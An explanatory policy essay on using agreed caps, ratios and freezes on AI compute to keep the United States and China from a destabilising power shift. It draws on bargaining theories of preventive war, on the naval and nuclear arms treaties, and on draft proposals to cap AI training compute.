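# Caps, ratios and freezes to prevent an AI power shift between rival states

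## How an agreed limit could prevent a power shift

An AI capacity limit is an agreement between states on how much of the machinery behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) each may build, hold or use. Earlier agreements set similar limits on weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set ratios for battleship tonnage, and the first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement on AI.

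Many people want limits on AI to allow time to make the systems safe. Caps, ratios and freezes could also prevent a power shift, which is a change in relative strength large enough to alter what each state could gain by force or threat. Such a shift could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If rivals expect AI to make one state much stronger within a few years, they may choose to fight now rather than live under the terms that state could impose later.

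### The commitment problem

War wastes lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win ought to prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why states sometimes fight anyway. The first is that states hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and have reasons to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem, in which states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even one that both would prefer to war, because no authority stands above them to enforce it.

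For AI, the most important form of the commitment problem is preventive war. Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining. A can promise today to stay generous once it is strong, but by then it will have every reason to ask for more, and B will have little choice but to agree. B can foresee this, so it may attack while its odds are still decent. This can happen even if neither state has misjudged the other and B doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the war over Kuwait. Control of Gulf oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining leverage over the United States, which relied on that oil, even though Iraq was not going to invade it. A state that watches a rival pull far ahead in AI could have the same worry about trade, technology or territory.

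Fearon also applied the argument to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have promised never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder anyway and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon cautioned that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made them readier to gamble but did not cause the war by itself. An approaching AI power shift is likewise more likely to make some other crisis dangerous than to start a war on its own.

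Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the argument into a general condition. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to concede enough to keep its rival from attacking. It can give up everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then win by fighting. If the most it can concede today, plus what it can credibly promise for tomorrow, is worth less to the rival than war now, the rival fights. Large, fast shifts in power are therefore dangerous, because bargaining fails when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by force.

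The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence, and holds that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two states, A and B, divide something worth 100 in each of three periods, 300 in all. If they go to war, the winner gets everything in all the remaining periods, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If they fight in the first period, each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 to each. An even split in every period would give each of them 150, so both would prefer to split.

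If A grows stronger before the second period, B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to p. A then has to leave B only what B could get by fighting over the last two periods, which is 200p − 10. Before the shift, A can give B at most the whole first period, worth 100. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 200p − 10 to B. B prefers peace only if this is at least 140, which requires p to be at least 0.25.

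| B's later chance of winning (p) | Most that B can get by waiting | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 190 | 140 | Peace |
| 0.30 | 150 | 140 | Peace |
| 0.25 | 140 | 140 | Peace, just |
| 0.10 | 110 | 140 | War |

If B's chance of winning a war is going to fall to 0.10, A would like to be able to promise B 50 in each later period, and would mean it at the time. But in the second period A can offer B a total of 10 instead of the promised 100, and B will accept because its chance of winning is by then so low.

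B's chance of winning can fall by half without B choosing to attack. A limit therefore does not have to preserve exact equality, as long as it keeps the shift below the threshold at which B would attack. A also benefits from the limit. Without one, B attacks and A ends up with 140. With a limit that holds B's chance of winning at 0.30, A gives B 90 in the first period and 50 over the later ones, and keeps 160.

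The figure of 0.25 is specific to this example and should not be applied to a treaty. If the same stakes ran for ten periods instead of three, B could tolerate a fall only to about 0.44, because what B can gain in one period makup for much less of the loss over a longer future. An agreement can also sometimes prevent war by slowing a shift rather than stopping it. If B's chance drops to zero in one step, B can get at most 100 by staying at peace, so it fights. If its chance falls to 0.25 in the second period and to zero only in the third, B can get 100 and then 40, which is exactly what war now would bring.

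B's cost of war cancels out in the example, because B loses 10 if it fights now and A takes the same 10 off B's share later. Fearon's own model, which has no final period, gives nearly the same result. In that model B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, c is B's cost of war, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight both sides put on the next period relative to the current one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so very patient states would fight over almost any shift.

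Powell's version leaves more room. War there destroys a lasting fraction, d, of everything at stake, and the declining state gets to keep what peace saves. For patient states, war then follows if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. A war that destroys a tenth of the stakes leaves room for a shift of about 11 percentage points. If it destroys a fifth, the room grows to 25 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough to make an attack pay. (The same change in the three-period example, with B keeping the 20 that the two sides save between them, lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15.)

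That last result is a serious objection to the whole worry when the rivals have nuclear weapons, because a war between them would probably destroy far more than half of what they are fighting over. The worry still applies if leaders come to think that AI could disarm the other side, or block its retaliation, while keeping their own losses bearable. It also applies in a weaker form to sabotage and blockades, which are less destructive than war and might still slow a rival down. How much slack a limit has therefore depends on beliefs about future wars that no one can check.

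### Taking away the shift

States can address a commitment problem by making promises about later conduct believable, for instance by finding a third party to guarantee them, or by preventing the change in strength that would make the promises worth breaking. Fearon briefly suggested the second approach, noting that a rising state may have an incentive to transfer away or limit "the sources of its new strength" because doing so may avoid an attack. Classical European diplomacy had a custom of this kind, called compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains.

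If state A promises not to abuse a future advantage over state B, it has to keep that promise when B is weakest and least able to punish a breach. A limit on capacity applies earlier, while the two are still close enough in strength for each to respond. A could still break the limit, but it would have to build the forbidden capacity first, and B could act during that time if it found out. This reduces the commitment problem from whether A would behave well once dominant to whether A could become dominant before B notices. A violation of the limit, or a withdrawal from it, that achieves this is called breakout.

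In the model, p, a state's chance of winning, has to stay within bounds, but inspectors cannot measure it directly. Negotiators can limit only the things that affect p, and the two sides may disagree about how much each one matters. Fearon recounts that in 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew far more about its own army than Russia did, but could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. AI developers likewise know things about their unreleased systems that rivals do not, so two states with equal hardware could still have very different ideas of who is ahead.

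In Powell's treatment of bargains over sources of power, states can keep adjusting without war if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. Bargaining can break down if the odds jump at some point, as they might when a mountain pass changes hands, although in his version the jump has to be fairly large. Nobody knows which case fits AI. If strength rises smoothly with capacity, a treaty can still work despite a mistake in its numbers. If strength jumps once AI systems can do AI research on their own, a state slightly over the limit could gain a great deal, so the limit would have to be set well below that point.

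Limits might also make war less likely by reducing what each side spends on deterrence. Powell shows that a state can prefer war even when power is stable, if deterring the rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, writing that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". A low limit would reduce that cost, but not one so high that both sides still spent heavily to reach it.

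### Caps, ratios, freezes and what they would count

A cap is an agreed upper limit on a quantity. A parity ratio is an agreed proportion between the parties' capacities, which need not be one to one despite the name. A freeze is an agreement to stop at present levels, for a fixed period or until a condition is met.

Caps, ratios and freezes can have quite different effects on a power shift. Suppose A holds 10 million AI chips and B holds 4 million. A freeze keeps those numbers. A ratio of five to two keeps the proportion but lets both sides grow. A cap of 12 million each would let B triple its stock while A grew by a fifth. If B reached equality too quickly, that would itself be a power shift, and A, as the declining state, would have a reason to act early. This is one reason an agreement that preserves an existing lead could be safer than one that abolishes it, though the side that is behind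 is unlikely to find it attractive.

Developers train a modern AI system by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished system to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the processing work that chips perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A treaty could cap the compute used in any one training run. That would restrict how large a system anyone trains, but not how many systems a state trains or how many copies it runs.

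Installed compute is the total processing capacity of the AI chips that a state or company holds, whereas training compute is the amount of processing used in one training run. A state with more installed compute can train more AI systems and run more of them at once for coding, weapons design or further AI research. Installed compute may therefore matter more to the balance of power than the compute used in any single training run.

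Neither quantity captures algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable system. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After two years, a frozen stock of chips could do what four times as many could do at the start. If both sides improve at the same pace, the balance between them may hold even as their systems grow more powerful. But if one side finds a better method and keeps it secret, the balance can shift even if neither side adds chips.

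### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have a channel for talking but have not agreed on a cap, ratio or freeze for AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on November 19.

On July 28, between the first two meetings, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab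 Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) and stressed that the signers were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

The letter is mainly about the risk of losing control of AI. It treats the balance between states only as an obstacle, because companies and countries face heavy pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement to pace AI development and one to prevent a power shift would need many of the same tools, above all a way for each side to know what the other is doing. But either could succeed without achieving the other's goal. Two states might slow down together while the gap between them widens, or keep a perfect ratio while both race.

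US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard objection on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, points out that this leaves open the possibility that Chinese cooperation would change the calculation, though it allows that it might not. Read literally, Bessent's objection applies to stopping alone and has little bearing on a limit that binds both sides. The same report describes a post by the Chinese state broadcaster that was widely taken as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. The post called for separating genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. A parity ratio does not fit easily with the demand for separation, because its purpose is to regulate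 the competition.

The September summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) thought these small steps were worthwhile because working groups can stop problems from escalating. That is reasonable, but an incident channel deals with accidents and misunderstandings, and a commitment problem can arise without either.

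In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if it does work, it governs how a state uses its strength without limiting how much strength it has.

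Bessent also said that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Such export controls limit China's compute but not America's, so if they succeed they enlarge the power shift that an agreed limit would be meant to prevent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

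## What naval and nuclear limits achieved

No two states have yet limited AI capacity, so the best evidence about such limits comes from older weapons. Five naval powers limited their battleships between the world wars. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their long-range nuclear forces for most of the period from 1972 to February 2026. Both sets of limits stopped growth in the weapons they covered, but much of the competition moved to weapons they did not cover.

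### The Washington ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which people then measured naval strength. None could easily afford them. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's naval budget grew more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of all government spending, and the British economy shrank by nearly a tenth in 1921 alone. When a conference opened in Washington that November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes stunned the other delegations by proposing an immediate halt to building and naming the ships each navy should give up.

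Five powers signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. Its text, in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), the State Department's documentary series, set these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
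| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each country's total tonnage limit for capital ships equalled fifteen ships of the maximum size for the United States and for Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. An aircraft carrier could normally weigh up to 27,000 tons.

The tonnage totals applied to replacement ships, so the navies would reach the exact ratio only as they replaced their aging ships. Until then, each power kept a list of named vessels. Britain's list came to 558,950 tons after some early swaps of old ships for new, and Japan's came to 301,320.

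The treaty also imposed a building holiday, so existing ships would age for a while. With a few exceptions, no power could start a capital ship until November 1931. The exceptions included two new British ships, which balanced what Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, describes as a compromise over nearly finished Japanese and American ones. After the holiday, a ship generally had to be twenty years old before it could be replaced.

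The treaty also committed the United States, Britain and Japan not to build new bases or strengthen existing defences on many of their Pacific islands. This covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans had insisted on 60. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 in return for the limit on fortifications. Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would struggle to fight in the western Pacific early in a war, so the deal left Japan dominant in its own waters despite its smaller navy. Hughes agreed partly because he thought Congress would never pay for the bases.

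The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships in all (Maurer and Maurer, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, 2023).

### Cruisers, carriers and Japan's exit

The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns wider than 8 inches. A navy could have as many cruisers as it could pay for, provided that each stayed within these limits. Naval designers built up to the limits, producing the heavy cruiser of the 1920s, which was close to 10,000 tons and had 8-inch guns.

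The treaty did cap total carrier tonnage, but the navies had so few carriers that the cap left plenty of room to build. It also let each power convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history published by the US Navy, argue that these rules did much to encourage carrier building. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In December 1941, aircraft from the *Akagi* and *Kaga* helped wreck the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor.

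The powers tried to limit total cruiser tonnage at Geneva in 1927, but France and Italy stayed away, and the other three could not agree on how to divide the tonnage of lighter ships. Cruisers had gone eight years without a total limit when the London Naval Treaty of April 1930 capped cruiser and destroyer tonnage. The treaty also extended the holiday on new capital ships through 1936, according to the text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on the site NavWeaps.

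The Washington treaty allowed any party to end the agreement for everyone by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan, where many officers had always resented the ratio, gave notice in 1934. Maurer and Maurer attribute Japan's withdrawal to politics on both sides of the Pacific. The Depression had turned Americans inward, and Japan's naval leaders came to think that American wealth would matter little if American politicians would not spend it on ships. For some years they were right. President Franklin Roosevelt continued to hold back on shipbuilding even after Japan had walked out of the next naval conference, hoping to tempt it back.

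When Roosevelt ordered a massive fleet at the end of the decade, Japan could not match it. Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan's leaders then attacked while they still had a head start. This closely resembles the preventive war that Fearon and Powell describe. Japan had other reasons to fight, above all its war in China and the American oil embargo, so the end of the naval limits explains only part of the decision. But the case suggests that a dangerous period can follow when a limit lapses, if one party can then build much faster than the other.

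### Unequal numbers in SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of long-range missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
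|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Either side could add submarine launchers up to its ceiling only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers.

The Soviet Union therefore had nearly 40 percent more launchers, but the United States signed anyway, partly because of timing. *SALT 1*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the Soviet land-based force grew during the talks from around 1,000 missiles to around 1,500, at some 200 a year. The United States had added none since 1967, so a freeze at existing levels was bound to favour the Soviet Union.

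The other reason was that launchers were only one part of nuclear strength. The United States had more long-range bombers, which the agreement left out, and its missiles were more accurate. It also led in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, describes the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for these advantages.

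The compensation had no fixed value, because the agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise. Soviet engineers could catch up on accuracy and MIRVs while keeping the extra launchers. The negotiators had tried to restrain this by barring both sides from enlarging a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. But the Soviet Union would not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, and it was soon testing the SS-19, which fitted the silos of an older missile and could carry twice the payload. By 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was arguing that the 1972 balance had been sound but would no longer be so by 1985.

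### Equality at Vladivostok

Many American politicians objected to the numbers themselves. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences, won an amendment to *Public Law 92-448* (1972), the resolution in which Congress approved the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. This request carried weight because the next agreement would be a treaty and need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

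The Pentagon history shows that equal limits had become a political requirement by October 1974. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a limit of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with the difference meant to offset British and French missiles. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger calculated that the planned American force had only 1,976. Filling even the lower quota would have meant keeping obsolete weapons or buying unnecessary ones, and Kissinger did not think another 200 Soviet launchers would bring any meaningful advantage. He still advised President Gerald Ford to press for equal numbers because of the reaction at home if Ford did not.

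Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal limits when they met at Vladivostok that November. Each side could have a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. This was their first agreed limit on MIRVs, but it was high, and they did not limit the weight that missiles could carry.

The follow-up talks soon stalled over weapons whose status the leaders had not settled. The United States was developing long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that a bomber could carry in large numbers, and the Soviet ambassador complained of "11,000 free warheads" outside the total. The Americans wanted to count a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, but the Soviets insisted it was not meant for intercontinental missions. The two sides did not sign the SALT II treaty until 1979, and the Senate never ratified it.

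### New START and its end

Later treaties counted warheads as well as launchers. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, according to the *Kyiv Independent*. The two governments extended it once, in 2021, for five years.

New START had weakened well before it expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, including its exchanges of data. According to FAS's *The Aftermath*, a US compliance report found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it at times. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump first said the idea sounded good, but later called the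 treaty a bad deal and declined to extend it. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan 2026, *New START*).

Neither side declared an immediate build-up. On February 12 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep respecting the limits if the United States did too, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. American officials said they were ready to expand their forces if the president ordered it. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. The United States instead proposed talks among several nuclear powers. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR),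 cites reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep discussing a successor, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons regardless of how those talks end.

The treaty's expiry also removed the framework for resuming inspections and data exchanges. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, warns that losing this information and the treaty's channel for dialogue could lead each side to plan for the worst. A state that keeps within the old limits does little to reassure a rival that cannot check.

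### How effort moved outside the limits

Heavy cruisers and MIRVs are the standard examples of arms limits pushing competition elsewhere. MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads for several targets, did more damage because they made striking first much more attractive, even with the same number of launchers on each side. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and one warhead is enough to destroy one silo. An attacker would have to fire all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy the other side's 1,000, leaving it with none. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker needs to fire only 334 and has 666 left.

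Real warheads sometimes fail or miss, which makes the exchange less favourable to the attacker. Even so, Schlesinger estimated in 1974 that improved Soviet missiles could reduce the main American force of about 1,000 land-based missiles to 100. Kissinger and the head of the CIA replied that American submarines and bombers would still be intact, so an attack would remain suicidal. They were probably right about deterrence, but a freeze meant to ease tensions had left the land-based missiles looking more vulnerable every year.

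The Pentagon historians conclude that SALT made the arms race worse because it left MIRVs and modernisation unrestricted. That is hard to show for MIRVs, since the United States was already fitting them before it signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American government briefing notes from that month, presented the exemption as a selling point because the new missiles would roughly double the warheads on the land-based force, from about 1,100 to about 2,100, while the number of launchers stayed the same. The limit mainly left out the programme that the United States most wanted to keep, rather than diverting American effort into MIRVs.

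The same thing happened inside the US government afterwards. According to the Pentagon history, by late 1973 the Defense Department would not give up any current programmes, and the White House staff would not draft a MIRV limit that meaningfully constrained the United States. Negotiators find it easiest to limit what neither side urgently wants more of, so the weapons left out of an agreement are likely to be the ones that matter most a decade later, even if nobody intends to evade it.

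### Did the limits cause the restraint?

Sceptics have long argued that states sign arms limits when they have already decided to stop, so a treaty records the balance but does little to maintain it. American documents provide good evidence for this. According to the 1972 briefing notes, the United States had "no plans or prospects" for more land-based launchers, and the Soviets perhaps did not intend to exceed their present numbers either. The Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 was more than 400 above what the United States planned to have. Hughes gave up Pacific fortifications that he did not expect Congress to fund. When Japan reconsidered its interests in the 1930s, the treaty delayed it by about two years.

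The strongest evidence on the other side comes from 1921. All three naval powers were short of money, but each was ready to keep building if the others did. President Warren Harding wanted six new battlecruisers, and privately told a journalist that the United States would race the other powers if they refused to settle. British and Japanese leaders believed it would. Austen Chamberlain, the British chancellor, thought the Americans would outstrip Britain, and Admiral Katō was certain that Japan could not compete. Money troubles might have slowed the three navies without any treaty, but it is much harder to believe that any of them would have scrapped modern ships, or ships under construction, while the others finished theirs.

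The case is weaker for the nuclear agreements, mainly because no one knows what the Soviet Union would have done without them. If it had kept adding 200 land-based missiles a year, it would have had another 1,000 by the time the Interim Agreement expired. That is an upper bound, and there are hints in the briefing notes that the build-up may have been ending. Ford told advisers that the Vladivostok levels were below every intelligence estimate of what the Soviets might build without an agreement, and Schlesinger supported this claim. But Ford was preparing to persuade the public to support the deal, and estimates of what a rival could build tend to be too high.

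Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of treaties with the dramatic fall in both stockpiles since the Cold War. The Cold War's end also gave both governments reason to cut, so the two causes are hard to separate. Russia was right up against the warhead limit in 2024, as one would expect if the limit was holding it back, but a state may also fill its quota simply to stay equal. The years after February 2026 should provide a better test. If both arsenals stay near 1,550 warheads with no treaty and no inspectors, there will be a strong case that the treaty limits were not what held them down.

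Overall, the treaties seem to have done more than record the existing balance of power, but only where each party already wanted to stop building if the others did. The Washington treaty turned that shared preference into an actual halt. It also averted a power shift, because the United States, the rising state, agreed not to build the fleet that the others feared. No treaty restrained a state for long once it preferred to race.

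Maurer and Maurer argue that rivals agree to limits when they fear American power, so the United States should build up its nuclear forces before it negotiates. Their history only partly supports this. Fear of being outbuilt did lead Japan to negotiate in 1921, but twenty years later, when no agreement Japan would accept was on offer, the same fear helped lead it to attack the United States.

### What carries over to AI

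The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage. The closest AI counterpart would be a cap on single training runs with no limit on installed compute, since states could then train many systems just below the cap. For battleships, the treaty limited both individual size and total tonnage, and competition largely stopped.

In AI, the counterpart to MIRVs is better software. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement that caps training compute and accepts that AI would keep advancing through better algorithms and training data. Such an agreement would also be harder to repair than SALT was. A state has to flight-test a missile with several warheads, and the other side can watch. The United States could therefore propose to count every missile of a type as having MIRVs once its owner had tested one that way. A company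 that finds a better training method can test it out of a rival's sight.

SALT I also gives reason to be wary of trading one side's larger numbers against the other's better technology. Suppose the United States allowed China more chips than it would otherwise accept because American models were better. Chinese developers might close the gap in a year or two, by copying or by their own work, and China would still have the chips. The Interim Agreement expired after five years, which limited the harm from misjudging the exchange, but five years would be a very long time for AI.

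Large data centres share some of the features that made battleships and silos suitable for limits, since they are expensive, hard to hide and possible to count. But they take much less time to build. Two years' notice of withdrawal was enough under the Washington treaty because battleships took years to build, and a state that left could not transform its fleet much faster than that. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. A state with enough chips in storage could leave an AI agreement and be far over its old limit in less than six months, a quarter of the Washington notice period.

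## Choosing what to limit

States build AI capacity in stages: they acquire chips and electricity, use them for research and training, and then deploy the trained systems, sometimes to do more AI research. A treaty could limit any of these stages, but a determined rival will look for an advantage in the others. Navies built more cruisers when treaties limited battleships, and the superpowers put multiple warheads on each missile (MIRVs) when treaties limited launchers.

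Most of the detailed AI proposals are about safety, and few set out to preserve a balance between states.

### Compute per training run

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty built around a global compute cap. It would ban civilian and military AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk estimates. Governments would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but could own as many as they liked.

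Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out a similar cap in much more detail. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft sets these rules:

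| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing system | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The draft measures hardware against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single H100 running at full speed would need 32 years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would need 12 days. The limit is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times as much computation.

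The separate limit of 10²³ covers post-training, the training that developers give a model after its main training run. The draft also treats any new training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without this lower limit, a state could keep improving one of the huge models that already exist.

If a run needs approval, the developer must hand over all its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can pause it if the system shows worrying abilities. That body can also grant exemptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

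A cap of this kind stops one state from putting far more compute into a single system than its rival can, but it does not limit the number of systems or copies. Scher and colleagues mostly did not restrict the running of existing models because controlling it would be more invasive. They warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once an AI could do much of the work of AI research.

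That point may have arrived. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the technology writer Michael Parekh describes the present stage as one in which AI does most of the work of building better AI while humans supervise. If so, a training cap agreed now would leave each state free to expand a research workforce it already has.

### Equal caps with unequal chips

Suppose state A has the equivalent of a million H100s and state B has 100,000. They agree that neither will train any system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Each uses half its chips for training and half to run AI workers, which are copies of an AI system doing jobs such as programming or research. The chips run at half their top speed, and each worker uses five (an invented figure).

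| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest permitted training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Runs of that size per day | 21 | 2 |
| AI workers | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Both states obey the same cap, but A gets ten times as much of everything else. It can use the extra runs as experiments. If one run in a thousand produced a valuable new method, A would find one about every seven weeks and B about every fifteen months. A could then use its methods to build better systems within the cap.

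A could also match B's training programme exactly, using only a twentieth of its own chips. The rest could run 190,000 AI workers, nineteen times as many as B has.

Suppose instead that the treaty fixes installed compute at five to three, and B has built up to 600,000 chips. With the same split, A could do 21 of those runs a day and B 13. A would have 100,000 workers and B 60,000. A could move chips between training and workers, but its total capacity could never exceed B's by more than two-thirds.

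The ratio doesn't limit the size of a single run, though. B could put all 600,000 chips into one system for 100 days and use about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2,600 times the old cap. If A were using most of its chips for other work, B might end up with the stronger system despite having less hardware.

Which agreement comes closer to parity depends on where military and economic strength comes from. If it depends mainly on having the single most capable system, an equal cap per run gets fairly close. If it depends on how much work a state's AI systems do in total, the cap hardly helps B at all. Both probably matter, which is a reason to combine the two limits, as the Washington treaty did for battleships. (Ten times the compute need not mean ten times the power in either case.)

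### Installed compute

A limit on installed compute requires counting chips, and because chips differ, a treaty needs a common unit for them. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which compares chips by how many operations they can do per second.

One draft agreement requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take at least two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone with a smaller cluster could break the draft's training ban only very slowly. The rule governs where chips are and what they do, but not how many a state owns, so a state may have ten times as many as its rival if inspectors can monitor them.

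The proposed agreement leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, even though this makes breakout quicker. If countries got rid of their chips and the factories that supply them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

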